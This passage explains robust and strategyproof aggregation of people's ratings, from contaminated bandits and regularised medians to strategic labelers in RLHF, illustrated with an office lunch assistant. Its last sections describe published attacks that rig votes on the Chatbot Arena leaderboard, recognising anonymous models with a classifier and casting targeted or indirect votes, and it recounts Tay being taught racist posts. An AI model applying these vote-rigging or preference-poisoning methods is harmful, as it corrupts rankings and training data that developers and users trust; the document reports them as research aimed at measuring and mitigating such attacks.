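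The median does this well only because the honest people agree. Suppose instead that their ratings are those in the dueling example, where six people rate A 1.0 and B 0.5, one rates them 0.7 and 0.9, and three rate them 0.1 and 0.7. If one of A's six supporters lies for B, the median still favours A, by 0.85 to 0.60, while the lightly trimmed mean ties at 0.625. If two of them lie, A's median drops to 0.40 and B's rises to 0.70. Because hardly any honest ratings of A are near the middle of the scale, those two people lower its median by 0.6, but they lower its mean by only 0.2.

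Using the median also changes the group's goal. With these tastes, if everyone reports honestly, A's median is 1.0, the same as it would be without the three people who rate it 0.1.

### The error that more data cannot remove

The daily median uses ten ratings of the same meal, but many learners get only one rating a round and have to compare ratings from different rounds. Suppose the assistant asks one colleague at random each day and doesn't record who answered. With one liar among the ten, each rating is false with probability 0.1. This is an example of Peter Huber's 1964 contamination model, in which a share 1 − ε of the data comes from the true distribution and a share ε comes from any other distribution.

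*Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) applies this model to a learner that has to find the best arm, defined as the one with the highest true median, in as few picks as possible. In its example, a researcher surveys academics to find the best-paid department, but some respondents hide their salaries or report them in the wrong currency. If salaries range up to $1 million, false answers from a tenth of respondents could move a department's mean by about $100,000. The median would usually move much less, because most salaries are close to it.

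But the estimate would still move, and collecting more answers would not correct it. Altschuler and colleagues give an example that also applies to the lunch venues. Suppose a venue's reported ratings are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.9, and one in five is false. The honest ratings could run from 0.4 to 0.8, with the liars supplying everything higher, which would make the true mean 0.6, like B's. Or the honest ratings could run from 0.5 to 0.9, with the liars supplying everything lower, which would make it 0.7, like A's. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, so it would be impossible to tell which is right, however many ratings were collected.

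In general, false ratings can push the median up to the 1/(2(1 − ε)) quantile of the honest ratings, and down by the corresponding amount. If two arms are closer together than the sum of their possible shifts, the learner can't tell which is better. The next table assumes that honest individual ratings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Share of false ratings | Largest shift in the median | Gap the learner cannot resolve |
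|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.028 | up to 0.056 |
| 20% | 0.064 | up to 0.127 |
| 30% | 0.113 | up to 0.226 |
| 40% | 0.193 | up to 0.387 |

The gap between venues A and B is 0.1. The assistant can still learn that A is better than B if one party in ten lies, but not if two do. It can tell A from venue C with three liars, but not with four.

Yes-or-no ratings remove the median's advantage. If 70 per cent of people like A and 60 per cent like B, both medians are "yes", and if one person in ten lies, the observed shares can become 63 per cent for A and 64 per cent for B.

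Altschuler and colleagues consider three kinds of adversary. An oblivious one fixes the false ratings in advance, and a prescient one chooses them knowing every honest rating, past and future. Both can move the median equally far. A malicious adversary can also choose which ratings to replace, such as by overwriting the most favourable reviews of A. When one rating in ten is false, this added choice raises the gap that the learner cannot resolve from 0.056 to 0.101, just enough to hide the difference between A and B.

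The number of picks a learner needs depends on the effective gap, which is the true gap minus the largest possible shift in each of the two medians. For A and B with one ordinary liar, the true gap is 0.1 and the effective gap is 0.044. Altschuler and colleagues prove that the number of picks grows like one over the square of the effective gap, and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a small logarithmic factor. Ordinary elimination needs little adaptation. Some faster algorithms don't work because they may drop the best arm if a nearly equal one survives, and those small errors accumulate under contamination.

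### Learners that expect a fixed share of lies

Niss and Tewari (2019), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, put a trimmed mean into UCB. Their adversary sees each pick first, but can never have falsified more than a share ε of any arm's ratings. They prove regret of order √(KT log T) if ε is small enough. For ratings between 0 and 1, the limit is

(smallest gap) / (4 × (smallest gap + 4)),

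which for the office is 0.6 per cent. One liar in ten is sixteen times too many. For any share below a quarter they have another bound, but it includes a term proportional to T.

Real feedback can easily exceed that limit. Niss and Tewari cite estimates that between 2 and 30 per cent of workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, give low-quality answers even after screening. They ran simulations with five arms, 1,000 rounds and 5 or 10 per cent false ratings. Their learners did only slightly worse than with honest ratings, while the regret of Tsallis-INF rose noticeably. The false ratings were drawn at random to favour the inferior arms, a milder attack than the theory allows. When all the false ratings came at the start, every learner they tested did badly.

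CRIMED, the algorithm of Agrawal and colleagues, aims for the lowest possible regret when rewards are normally distributed with a known variance. It gives each arm an index and picks the arm with the lowest. For the arm with the highest median so far, the index is log N, where N is the number of times the learner has picked it. For any other arm it is

N × D(g + g₀) + log N,

where g is the amount by which the arm's median falls short of the highest, and g₀ is the largest gap the learner cannot resolve, as in the table above. CRIMED adds g₀ because false ratings may have narrowed the observed gap by that much. The function D(x) measures how much one rating reveals, on average, about which of two arms is better when their true means differ by x and the adversary has made them look as alike as possible. It is zero for every x up to g₀. An arm with little evidence against it has a low index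 and gets another try, and so does a neglected arm once the leader's log N has grown large enough.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that the worst false ratings force any learner that does well on all such problems to pick an inferior arm at least about log T / D(gap) times. CRIMED achieves this minimum as T grows. For the lunch app's 100,000 rounds, with individual ratings as in the table and one in ten false, the formula gives about 880 visits to B and 31 to C, compared with 92 and 10 if everyone is honest. The loss is about 97 points instead of 12, whereas a learner that used the plain average would settle on B and lose nearly 10,000. But if two ratings in ten are false, D is zero for A and B, and no algorithm can guarantee logarithmic regret.

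The operator must also know an upper limit, below one half, on the share of false ratings. If half of all ratings were false, A and B could look identical, like the two arms whose rewards an adversary swapped by coin toss. Agrawal and colleagues show that a learner without such a limit cannot achieve logarithmic regret.

Trimmed means need similar information, since someone has to decide how much to trim. The estimator in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) takes the share of false reports as an input. Even when that share is known, a small batch may contain more false reports than expected. If the assistant asks one random colleague a day, a single liar will supply two or more of ten ratings about 26 per cent of the time, so dropping one rating from each end is often not enough. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via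 Batching* (2026) modifies the trimmed mean to allow for this variation.

The experiments with CRIMED test less demanding conditions than its theory covers. Agrawal and colleagues used three arms with means of 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and falsified 1 per cent of rewards. In the harsher tests, the false rewards centred on 10 for the inferior arms and −20 for the best one. Regret grew in proportion to T for a version of the algorithm that used ordinary means, but only logarithmically for CRIMED. On a scale from 0 to 1, a range check would have rejected those false rewards, and falsifying 1 per cent of ratings could have moved a mean by at most 0.01. Agrawal and colleagues expect their results to extend to other symmetric distributions with a single peak, but the ratings of a divided office are neither symmetric nor single-peaked.

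### Fake accounts

Limiting the share of false ratings amounts to limiting how many accounts each person controls. Suppose nine honest people rate the venues at their true means, and a tenth opens extra accounts to promote venue C. Three accounts are enough under the plain average. The median raises the number to nine, which is a modest obstacle if accounts are free. Once the fake accounts outnumber the honest people, a median or trimmed mean favours the attacker, because the honest ratings are the outliers.

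Promoting an option that few people have rated takes even fewer accounts. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) point out that some items on social media will have no scores from honest users, and that a single malicious user can set the median of such an item to any value. They also cite Facebook's removal of 15 billion fake accounts in two years. No estimator can limit how many accounts one party controls, so the operator has to do so by means other than the ratings, such as checking identities or accepting only employees.

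### Sincere minorities

The theory assumes that each arm has one true distribution of ratings and treats everything else as contamination. When a group's members have different needs, somebody has to decide whose ratings belong to the true distribution.

Suppose seven people rate A 0.8 and three rate it 0, while all ten rate B 0.6. B has the higher average, 0.60 to 0.56, but A has the higher median, 0.80 to 0.60. If the three have a stake in B and would actually enjoy A as much as everyone else, the median gives the right choice, and following the average would lose 0.2 a day. If they have an allergy and can't eat at A, following the median means the office goes every day to a restaurant where three of its members can't eat. The ratings are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only ratings can get both right.

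Better methods of finding outliers do not help. Niss and Tewari also test the shorth mean, which averages the ratings in the shortest interval that contains a chosen share of them. It suits lies that all point the same way because it can drop three low ratings without dropping three high ones. With the share set at seven in ten, it would remove exactly the ratings of the three people with the allergy. *Online Influence Maximization with Semi-Bandit Feedback under Corruptions* (2024) describes an algorithm for bandits with many users that tries to identify the corrupted ones. An operator who used ratings alone to identify corrupted users would face the same ambiguity and might also label honest people as attackers.

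### Limits on each person's influence

An alternative is to keep everybody's ratings but limit how far any one person can move a score. Allouah and colleagues require that removing one voter never change an option's score by more than a fixed amount L. Then F malicious voters can shift the score by at most F × L, and the operator doesn't have to identify them.

Neither the mean nor the median meets this condition. When only one person has rated an option, that person determines both. The median can also jump when opinion is evenly divided. If five people rate a venue 0 and five rate it 1, one more rating of 0 or 1 moves the median from 0.5 to that value.

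Allouah and colleagues therefore propose a regularised median. With a default score of 0.5, it is the value z that minimises

(z − 0.5)² / 2L + sum over voters of |z − rating|.

Each rating pulls the score towards itself with the same force at any distance, and the first term pulls the score back towards 0.5. With L = 0.05, a new venue with one fake rating of 1 scores 0.55, whereas the mean and median would both be 1. In the earlier example with three people lying for venue C, venue A still scores 0.70 and venue C still scores 0.40.

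The limit also reduces honest people's influence. If the first visitor to an excellent new restaurant sincerely rates it 1, it also scores only 0.55. A stricter limit can erase real differences between restaurants. With L = 0.02 and the same three liars, A and B both score 0.58, so the assistant can no longer rank them. In the allergy example, L = 0.05 gives A a score of 0.70, between the mean and the median. With 70 people who rate A 0.8 and 30 who rate it 0, the score is 0.80, and the minority has no more effect than under an ordinary median.

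Allouah and colleagues give a second rule that lets minorities count in larger groups, because it equals the plain average once enough people have voted. With scores from 0 to 1 and a per-person limit of L, this takes 4/L voters, or 80 if L is 0.05. An office of ten would need an L of 0.4, four times the influence one person has under ordinary averaging. Allouah and colleagues also conjecture that when each voter scores only a few options, no rule with a per-person limit can always recover a preference that most of the sufficiently active voters share.

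This second rule doesn't protect against a fixed share of liars. In an office of 80 with eight people lying for B, it returns the plain averages of 0.63 and 0.64, and B wins again. The limit holds for each of the eight, but together they could move a score by up to 0.4. For F × L to stay the same as a group grows, L has to shrink in proportion to the group's size, and ordinary averaging on a fixed scale already does that. A per-person limit is more useful when an option has so few ratings that a few accounts could otherwise decide its score, but only if the operator can stop one person from opening many accounts.

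## Stakeholders who misreport to get their way

A limit on each person's influence reduces what a lie can achieve, but a colleague who prefers B may still get a better lunch by rating A at 0. Under a strategyproof rule, nobody can gain by lying, whatever the others report, so honesty is each person's dominant strategy. The office would then have less need to detect or outweigh lies. However, strategyproof rules that work for any preferences serve a group badly, and the better ones require people's preferences to have a special form.

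### What voting theory rules out

Suppose ten colleagues each vote for a lunch venue, the venue with the most votes wins, and ties go to the venue that comes first alphabetically. Four people vote for A, four for B and two for C, so A wins. Both of C's supporters prefer B to A. If one of them votes for B instead, B wins by five votes to four, and that person gets a venue they like better by misreporting their favourite.

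Switching to a different voting rule would only change which elections people can manipulate. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved this for rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which the same person's favourite always wins. With only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win.

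Gibbard extended the result in 1978 to rules that use chance. As Fickinger and colleagues state it, every strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules, each of which either lets one person determine the outcome or chooses between two fixed options. The office could draw a colleague at random each day and go to that person's favourite venue, or draw two venues at random and hold a majority vote between them.

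Under both lotteries, everyone does best by reporting honestly, and for some groups the results are quite good. In the dueling example, six people like A best and four like B best. With those tastes, drawing a colleague sends the office to A on 60 per cent of days, for an average rating of 0.66. Drawing a pair of venues sends it to A on two days in three, for an average of 0.667. Always going to A would give 0.70, so over 10,000 days the office loses 400 points with the first lottery and 333 with the second. Because neither lottery learns, the regret grows in proportion to T.

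The theorem still applies when people give richer feedback than votes. Fickinger and colleagues apply it to a robot that watches several people carry out a task and then does the task for all of them. Each person's whole sequence of actions counts as their vote.

### Labelers with different aims

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much worse these limits make a learner that trains on several people's comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a system, often a language model, to produce the kind people prefer.

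In the model, each of k labelers answers n comparisons. As in a linear bandit, labeler i's reward for an option with features x is x·θ_i, where θ_i lists how much that labeler cares about each feature. A logistic curve converts differences in reward into vote probabilities, as in the dueling model of Di and colleagues. The learner collects all the answers and then fixes a policy for every situation. If each situation involves only one choice, this is a contextual bandit problem. The learner tries to maximize the average reward across labelers.

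A dishonest labeler picks false preferences θ_i and answers every comparison as someone with those preferences would. This definition excludes a labeler who waits to see the pairs and flips only selected answers.

An example with two colleagues choosing between two restaurants shows why existing methods are open to manipulation. One colleague cares only about fish and the other only about vegetables. The first restaurant scores 1/2 for both fish and vegetables, while the second scores 3/4 for fish and 0 for vegetables. If both colleagues are honest, the total reward is 1 at the first restaurant and 3/4 at the second, so the learner picks the first and the fish lover gets 1/2. Now suppose the fish lover claims to dislike vegetables as much as they like fish. Their apparent reward from the first restaurant drops to 0, the totals become 1/2 and 3/4, and the learner picks the second restaurant.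 The fish lover then gets 3/4 and the other colleague gets 0.

Kleine Buening et al. use these numbers to show that a lie can manipulate a published method that maximises total reward. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of whoever is worst off. In the MaxMin-RLHF example, the other colleague cares equally about fish and vegetables, so they get 3/8 from the second restaurant. The fish lover pretends to get 0 from the first restaurant and so appears to be the one who is worst off.

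### Overstating a feature that nobody cares about

A single liar can do much more damage than this. Suppose ten colleagues are choosing between two restaurants. Nine of them care a little about food, and each would get a reward of 0.11 from the first restaurant, which has good food. The tenth cares only about the view. The second restaurant has terrible food, a slight view worth 0.01 to the tenth colleague, and loud music, which makes no difference to anyone. If everyone reports honestly, the totals are about 1 for the first restaurant and 0.01 for the second.

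The tenth colleague can change the outcome by claiming to care only about music, as strongly as the learner allows. The music restaurant then scores 0.99995 against 0.99990 for the other. Exaggerating a love of views would not work, because the learner limits how strong a preference anyone can express, and there is plenty of music but hardly any view. The lie cuts the group's true total from almost 1 to 0.01 and leaves the liar better off by 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one labeler can use this method to bring the loss arbitrarily close to total.

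The construction depends on the honest people having mild preferences. Each of the nine uses only a ninth of the strength the learner allows. If they all cared about food as strongly as possible, their rewards would add up to about 9, and one liar whose reward is capped at 1 could not outweigh them.

### At most 1/k of the best welfare

Making a method strategyproof can reduce the reward it achieves. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method gets at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of stakeholders, even with unlimited data.

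The proof turns an election into a learning problem. Each option has its own feature, and each labeler gets a reward of 1 from their favourite, slightly less than 1 from their second choice, and almost nothing from the rest. A strategyproof learner would then be a strategyproof voting rule, so if it is deterministic, it must either always choose one labeler's favourite (a dictatorship) or always pick from the same two options. The dictator's favourite may be everyone else's least preferred option, which gives an average reward of about 1/k across k labelers, while the dictator's second choice may be everyone else's favourite and give nearly 1. If the learner always picks from the same two options, both may be worth almost nothing to every labeler.

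Suppose an office uses a rule that involves chance to choose a restaurant. Each of ten colleagues has a different favourite, but they all have the same second choice and like it nearly as much. Going there would give an average reward of almost 1. Drawing a colleague at random and going to their favourite never leads there, and gives about 0.1. A lottery over pairs of restaurants might include the shared second choice, but the office has to fix the lottery before anyone reports. If hundreds of restaurants could turn out to be the shared choice, the lottery will rarely pick the one that is.

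When rewards cannot be negative, picking one of the k labelers at random and choosing their favourite always secures at least 1/k of the best reward, because each person has a 1/k chance of being picked. No general theorem could therefore give a worse figure than 1/k. In the ordinary office, where A is both popular and best on average, the same lottery gets 94 per cent of the best reward. The losses are severe when a compromise is much better for the group than any individual's favourite.

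### Why medians can make honesty pay

The impossibility theorems assume that people may hold any preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues build on an exception that Hervé Moulin studied in 1980, single-peaked preferences. In this case, the options lie along a line, and each person has an ideal point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction.

Suppose five colleagues are choosing a time for lunch, and their ideal times are 11:30, 12:00, 12:15, 13:00 and 14:00. The median is 12:15. The person who wants 13:00 cannot make the median later, because their time is already after it. Saying 15:00 would change nothing, and saying 11:00 would move the median to 12:00, further from what they want. If the group used the average instead, which is 12:33, that person could say 15:15 and get lunch at exactly 13:00.

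Taking the median of each venue's ratings protects a group against a few arbitrary lies, but it doesn't have this property. Suppose three people rate A at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and B at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5. The medians are 0.6 and 0.5, so A wins. The second person prefers B, and by rating A at 0, they lower its median to 0.4 and B wins. They want to eat at B rather than bring A's score close to their own rating of A, and that preference is not single-peaked in A's score.

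### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues instead take the median of what people say about each feature. Their learner works in four steps:

1. From each labeler's answers, it estimates θ_i by maximum likelihood.
2. Around each estimate, it draws a region that very probably contains the θ_i the labeler reported. With d features and a failure probability of δ, the radius is of order √((d + log(k/δ))/n).
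3. It takes one candidate from each labeler's region and finds the median weight for each feature separately. Repeating this for every combination of candidates gives a set of possible medians.
4. For each policy, it works out the reward under the least favourable median in the set. It then picks the policy for which this worst case is best.

The method assumes that the average feature values the available policies can produce fill a hyperrectangle, or box, so the learner can set each feature to any level within its limits without affecting the others. A caterer who can vary spice and portion size independently would satisfy this assumption. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if its weight is negative.

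This assumption splits the decision into d separate two-way choices, and a majority vote on a two-way choice is strategyproof. Consider a colleague who likes spicy food. If the median weight on spice is already positive, they get what they want by being honest. If it is negative, exaggerating how much they like spice leaves them on the same side of the median and changes nothing. The rule is therefore fully strategyproof when the learner knows every reported θ_i exactly.

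A choice among a few restaurants rarely satisfies the assumption, because each restaurant's features come as a bundle. In an ordinary bandit, where every arm has its own feature, choosing arm A more often means choosing another arm less often, so the possible averages never fill a box. The proof of the 1/k limit uses options of this kind.

### What a lie can still gain

Since the learner has to estimate θ_i from a limited number of answers, a small incentive to lie remains. If someone likes spice only slightly, noise may make it seem that they dislike it, and exaggerating would guard against that. With probability at least 1 − δ, the most a labeler can gain by lying is of order

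κ_i √((d + log(k/δ))/n).

Quadrupling the number of comparisons per labeler therefore halves the possible gain from lying, if κ_i stays the same. κ_i is larger when the labeler's comparisons reveal little about some of the policies the learner might choose. Guarantees for honest data usually require good information only about the best policy, but a lie could steer the learner to any policy, so here the comparisons must be informative about all of them. Labelers cannot increase κ_i by lying, because it depends on the pairs they see and not on their answers.

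The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most order

√(d log(k/δ)/k) + k √((d + log(k/δ))/n) × (coverage of the best policy),

where the coverage factor plays the same role as κ_i, but for the best policy alone. The bound also holds if people exaggerate in the direction of their true tastes, since this only makes it easier for the learner to tell which features they like.

The second term measures estimation error. It has a factor of k because the proof adds up the errors of all the labelers. Ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage, each labeler would have to answer about k³ comparisons to make this term as small as the first, or 1,000 each for ten labelers and a million each for a hundred. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove only that every method must lose at least order √(d/n), so a better analysis or algorithm might remove the k.

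The first term measures the difference between the median and the average, and the bound implies that it vanishes as the number of labelers grows. This is true only if the mean and median of people's weights are the same in the population, as in a symmetric distribution, which the proof assumes without stating. Suppose six in ten people like spice slightly, with a weight of 0.1, and four in ten hate it, with a weight of −0.9. If the caterer can set spice anywhere from −1 to 1, the median rule sets it to 1, for an average reward of −0.3, while the opposite setting would give 0.3. As in the allergy example, the median rule's choice harms a minority with a lot to lose. Asking 1,000 people instead of ten would not change either average.

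The analysis also assumes that people answer all the comparisons before the learner makes any choice. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend it to problems where each choice affects later situations, but not to a bandit learner that decides what to ask next based on earlier answers. With such a learner, a lie can also change what it learns about other people.

### Giving more weight to people who were right

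Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, do consider feedback that arrives over many rounds. In each round, N people report how likely it is that one answer is better than another. The learner uses a weighted average of their reports and later finds out which answer was better. It then multiplies each person's weight by

1 − α × (report − outcome)²,

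where the outcome is 1 or 0 and α is a small constant. If a round has several questions, it uses the average squared error.

Somebody who wants as much weight as possible should report their real belief. A person who thinks the probability is 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 if they say so, and 0.40 if they say 1. But whether honesty is the best strategy depends on the exact formula for the weights. A later paper, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), gives an example in which the learner assigns a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 to those within 0.5, and 0 to the rest. The same person then expects a weight of 0.3 if they report honestly and 0.6 if they say 0.8. The paper also proves that Hedge, a standard method that shrinks weights exponentially with the squared error, encourages people to exaggerate.

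With the right α, the learner's total squared error exceeds that of the most accurate person by at most 3√(T ln N / 2). For N = 10 people and T = 10,000 rounds, that is about 322. The squared error in any one round is at most 1.

All of this requires a fact against which people's reports can be checked. The 2026 paper uses questions such as whether a certain road was congested, which can be checked afterwards with sensors in the road surface. The office has no such way to check whether A is a better place for lunch than B. It could treat the majority's opinion as the outcome, but then it would penalise people for having unusual needs. With ten people and 10,000 rounds, α is 0.0143. If the majority always favours A and one person with an allergy always reports 0, that person's weight falls within 320 rounds to 1 per cent of the weight of a colleague who always reports 1. They could keep their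 influence only by reporting what everyone else wants. Hao and Duan point out the same flaw in methods that infer the right answer from agreement among workers, who can gain weight by siding with the majority.

The proof also assumes that people want weight for its own sake. (The 2026 paper refers to "influence or payment", but the payment is the weight itself.) A stakeholder who instead wants a particular lunch could answer accurately on matters that don't interest them, then lie about B once they have built up weight. By a bound in the 2026 paper, with the same α, someone who starts lying with ten times a colleague's weight, and whose expected squared error is at least 0.1 larger from then on, might stay ahead of that colleague for up to 1,600 rounds.

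A difference in motive also explains why the 2024 paper finds that the median does not encourage honesty. Moulin's voters want the result to be close to their ideal point, but the paper's labelers want the learner to pick their own report as the median, so they all end up reporting the same number, whatever they believe.

In their 2024 simulations, Hao and Duan used the task of summarising Reddit posts but generated both the labelers' preferences and the correct answers at random, so the simulations don't test how real people behave.

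### Charging people for their influence

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses money to make lying unprofitable. In its model, each labeler divides a probability of 1 among the possible answers to show how much they like each one, and the learner combines these reports.

The first rule takes the lowest probability anyone gives to each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose everyone except one person reports 0.2 for the first answer and 0.8 for the second, and that person believes 0.6 and 0.4. An honest report from that person gives a result of 1/3 and 2/3. If the person instead reports 13/15 and 2/15, the result is exactly the 0.6 and 0.4 they believe, however many people disagree.

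One remedy adapts the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism from auction theory, which charges each person for the loss their report causes others. The learner picks the combined opinion with the smallest total distance from all the reports. Each person then pays the others' total distance from this opinion, minus the smallest total the others could have had without that person's report.

The same charge would work for the office if one rating point were worth the same sum of money to everyone. Suppose nine people rate A at 0.7 and B at 0.6, and the tenth person's honest ratings are 0.5 and 0.9. If everyone reports honestly, A wins by 6.8 to 6.3, and the tenth person pays nothing and gets 0.5. If the tenth person reports 0 and 1 instead, B wins by 6.4 to 6.3. The other nine then get 5.4 instead of the 6.3 they would have had at A, so the tenth person pays the difference of 0.9. The meal at B is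 worth 0.9 to them, so after the charge they end up with 0 instead of 0.5.

The charge aligns each person's interest with the group's. It leaves each person with their own reward plus everyone else's reported reward, minus an amount that their report cannot affect. They therefore want the learner to maximise that total, which it does if they report honestly. Park and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy and that the outcome maximises the group's welfare, before counting the charges. The mechanism avoids both the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and the 1/k limit because everyone in the model values money in the same way.

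In practice, the same charge deters people with little money more strongly than others. Someone must also have the power to collect it. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could tax labelers or a company could adjust their pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many applications.

Even where charges are possible, a group of liars can avoid them. In the dueling example, B would overtake A if its four supporters rated A at 0 and B at 1. If any one of the four were left out, the other nine people's ratings would total 6.0 for both A and B, so no single liar appears to have caused a loss, and nobody pays anything. Hao and Duan (2026) note that Moulin's median withstands coordinated groups as long as preferences are single-peaked.

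### Learning from choices that cost something

Falsely rating a lunch at 0 takes no sacrifice, but eating one you don't like does. Fickinger and colleagues use this difference to give people a reason to be honest without charging anyone. In their multi-principal assistance games, a robot acts for several people with different preferences. Each person first acts alone and keeps the reward, and the robot learns from those actions before acting for the whole group.

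Lying is easy when people's own actions matter little to them. Many methods that learn from demonstrations try to match the average features of what people did. One person can shift that average to their own ideal, as the colleague did by asking for lunch at 15:15. Fickinger and colleagues show how to compute the best such lie efficiently, so computational difficulty does not prevent this manipulation.

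Let β be the weight a person puts on the result of their own action, relative to the robot's. If rewards run from 0 to M, and a person's favourite is better than any lesser option by at least γ, a person who gives a false demonstration loses at least βγ from their own action and gains at most M from the robot's. Honest demonstrations are therefore a dominant strategy when β is above M/γ, whatever rule the robot uses. On a scale from 0 to 1 with a γ of 0.2, M/γ is 5, so each person would need to care more than five times as much about the lunches they choose themselves as about those the assistant chooses.

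Smaller costs can also help. Take an election with three voters and three options, where a tie leads to a random draw. Suppose a voter's rewards are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two voters split between this voter's second and third choices. An honest vote leads to a three-way tie worth 0.33 on average, while a vote for the second choice secures 0.4. If the voter also has to consume whatever they vote for, and cares equally about both results, honesty gives 0.83 in total and lying gives 0.80. If each voter's rewards add up to 1, a third of all possible reward profiles make lying worthwhile when voting is free. When β is 1, only a ninth do. (An earlier version of the paper, by Fickinger and colleagues, gives a ninth as the size of the reduction, but direct calculation supports the later figure.)

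Fickinger and colleagues apply the idea to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to post racist comments. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences for the author.

The condition on β limits how much a group can delegate. If an assistant chooses most of the lunches, people choose few meals themselves, so they lose little by giving a false demonstration compared with what they might gain from it. β would also have to be much higher to keep people honest if they had an outside interest, such as a share in B's profits.

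Demonstrations show only what each person likes best, which can be too little to identify the best option for the group, even if everybody is honest. Suppose one person's rewards for three options are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another's are 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others, but neither person would demonstrate it. A robot that watches for a while and then settles on one of the demonstrated options would lose 0.2 of total reward in every later round. In their earlier paper, Fickinger and colleagues prove that regret can therefore grow in proportion to T with several people, but is zero with one.

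To learn about second choices, they propose that the robot carry out each option only the first time a given person asks for it. Since people prefer to have good things sooner, each person asks for their favourite first, then their second choice, and so on. An option scores 1 point each time someone asks for it first, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. The robot then picks an option with probability proportional to its score. It also sometimes stops early and picks an option at random. If there are M options and each person's rewards add up to 1, the best possible total is at most of order √(M log M) times this method's average total. In the two-person example, leaving aside the early stops, the compromise scores 1 point and the others 1.33 each. The robot picks the compromise 27 per cent of the time, and the expected total is 0.65, compared with 0.80 for always picking it.

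## What has been measured on systems that learn from many people's votes

Of the systems researchers have measured, three kinds are closest to the lunch assistant: public rankings of language models, language models tuned on users' ratings, and stored comparisons that developers use for training. The researchers either added simulated votes to copies of real records or trained small models themselves, and none cast a false vote on a working service.

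### Votes on anonymous language models

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website where anyone can ask a question, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. To rank them, it uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model i a score s_i and assumes that i beats j with probability

e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j)).

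The site uses the scores that make all the recorded votes most probable. A high ranking brings publicity and customers, so developers have a reason to cheat.

An attacker who wants to raise or lower a model's ranking must first recognise its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 22 models, collected 50 answers from each, and trained a simple classifier that counts words. With well-chosen questions, it was right more than 95 per cent of the time for most models. They then added an attacker to a simulation built on 1.67 million real votes. The attacker voted for or against the target model whenever the classifier identified it, and otherwise abstained.

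| Move | Votes the model already had | Attacker's votes | Pairs the attacker had to view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th place to 4th | 47,703 | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th place to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 3rd place down to 4th | 77,509 | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 129th place to 125th | 2,443 | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker casts few votes but has to view many pairs, because with 129 models and pairs drawn almost uniformly at random, the target appears in only about one pair in 65. To move a model from fifth place to first, the attacker must therefore view about an eighth as many pairs as there are votes in the dataset.

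### Votes on pairs that don't include the target

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears wastes most of the pairs. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses the other pairs too. A model's Bradley–Terry score depends on how strong its opponents appear to be, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's score. For every pair, the attacker works out which vote would most improve the target's position.

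On a similar set of 1.7 million votes, 20,000 pairs rigged in this way raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on the target's own pairs. Even if the target never appeared, the attack raised it by five or six places. (Min and colleagues write in their abstract that hundreds of votes can be enough, but their main experiments use 20,000.)

The attacker doesn't need the voting records. An attack that used only the published scores gained nearly as many places as one that used every past vote. When the attacker could not identify the models in half the pairs, the attack using only scores gained six places, while the one using past votes gained four.

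Those tests assumed perfect recognition, except for a more realistic one that used 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and a trained classifier. In that test, the two versions gained about five and three places. Min and colleagues also tried their classifier on 360 answers from three models on the real site, and it identified 328 of them.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found that a much simpler rule works almost as well as calculating the best vote each time. The attacker votes for the target model if it is in the pair, and otherwise for whichever answer seems worse, which tends to pull down the models above the target. On a set of about 100,000 votes covering 55 models, adding 10,000 votes raised some models by 15 places with the simpler rule, and some by 20 with calculated votes. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes.

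### Changing the ranking without a false vote

Fleisig and colleagues trace these weaknesses to the Borda count, the average win rate that made B the winner in the dueling example. Earlier work had shown that the Bradley–Terry model implicitly ranks options in the same way. In the dueling example, A would win if it and B were the only venues, but adding venue C makes B the winner. B's owner could therefore win by nominating C, even if everyone votes honestly.

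The equivalent on a ranking site is to raise a target model by submitting copies of another model that the target beats more reliably than its rivals do. With ten copies, Fleisig and colleagues raised some models by up to 15 places, in one case from 19th to 4th. The real ranking may already contain smaller effects of this kind. Including or leaving out one company's family of models shifted others by up to four places, although removing the same number of votes at random produced part of this shift.

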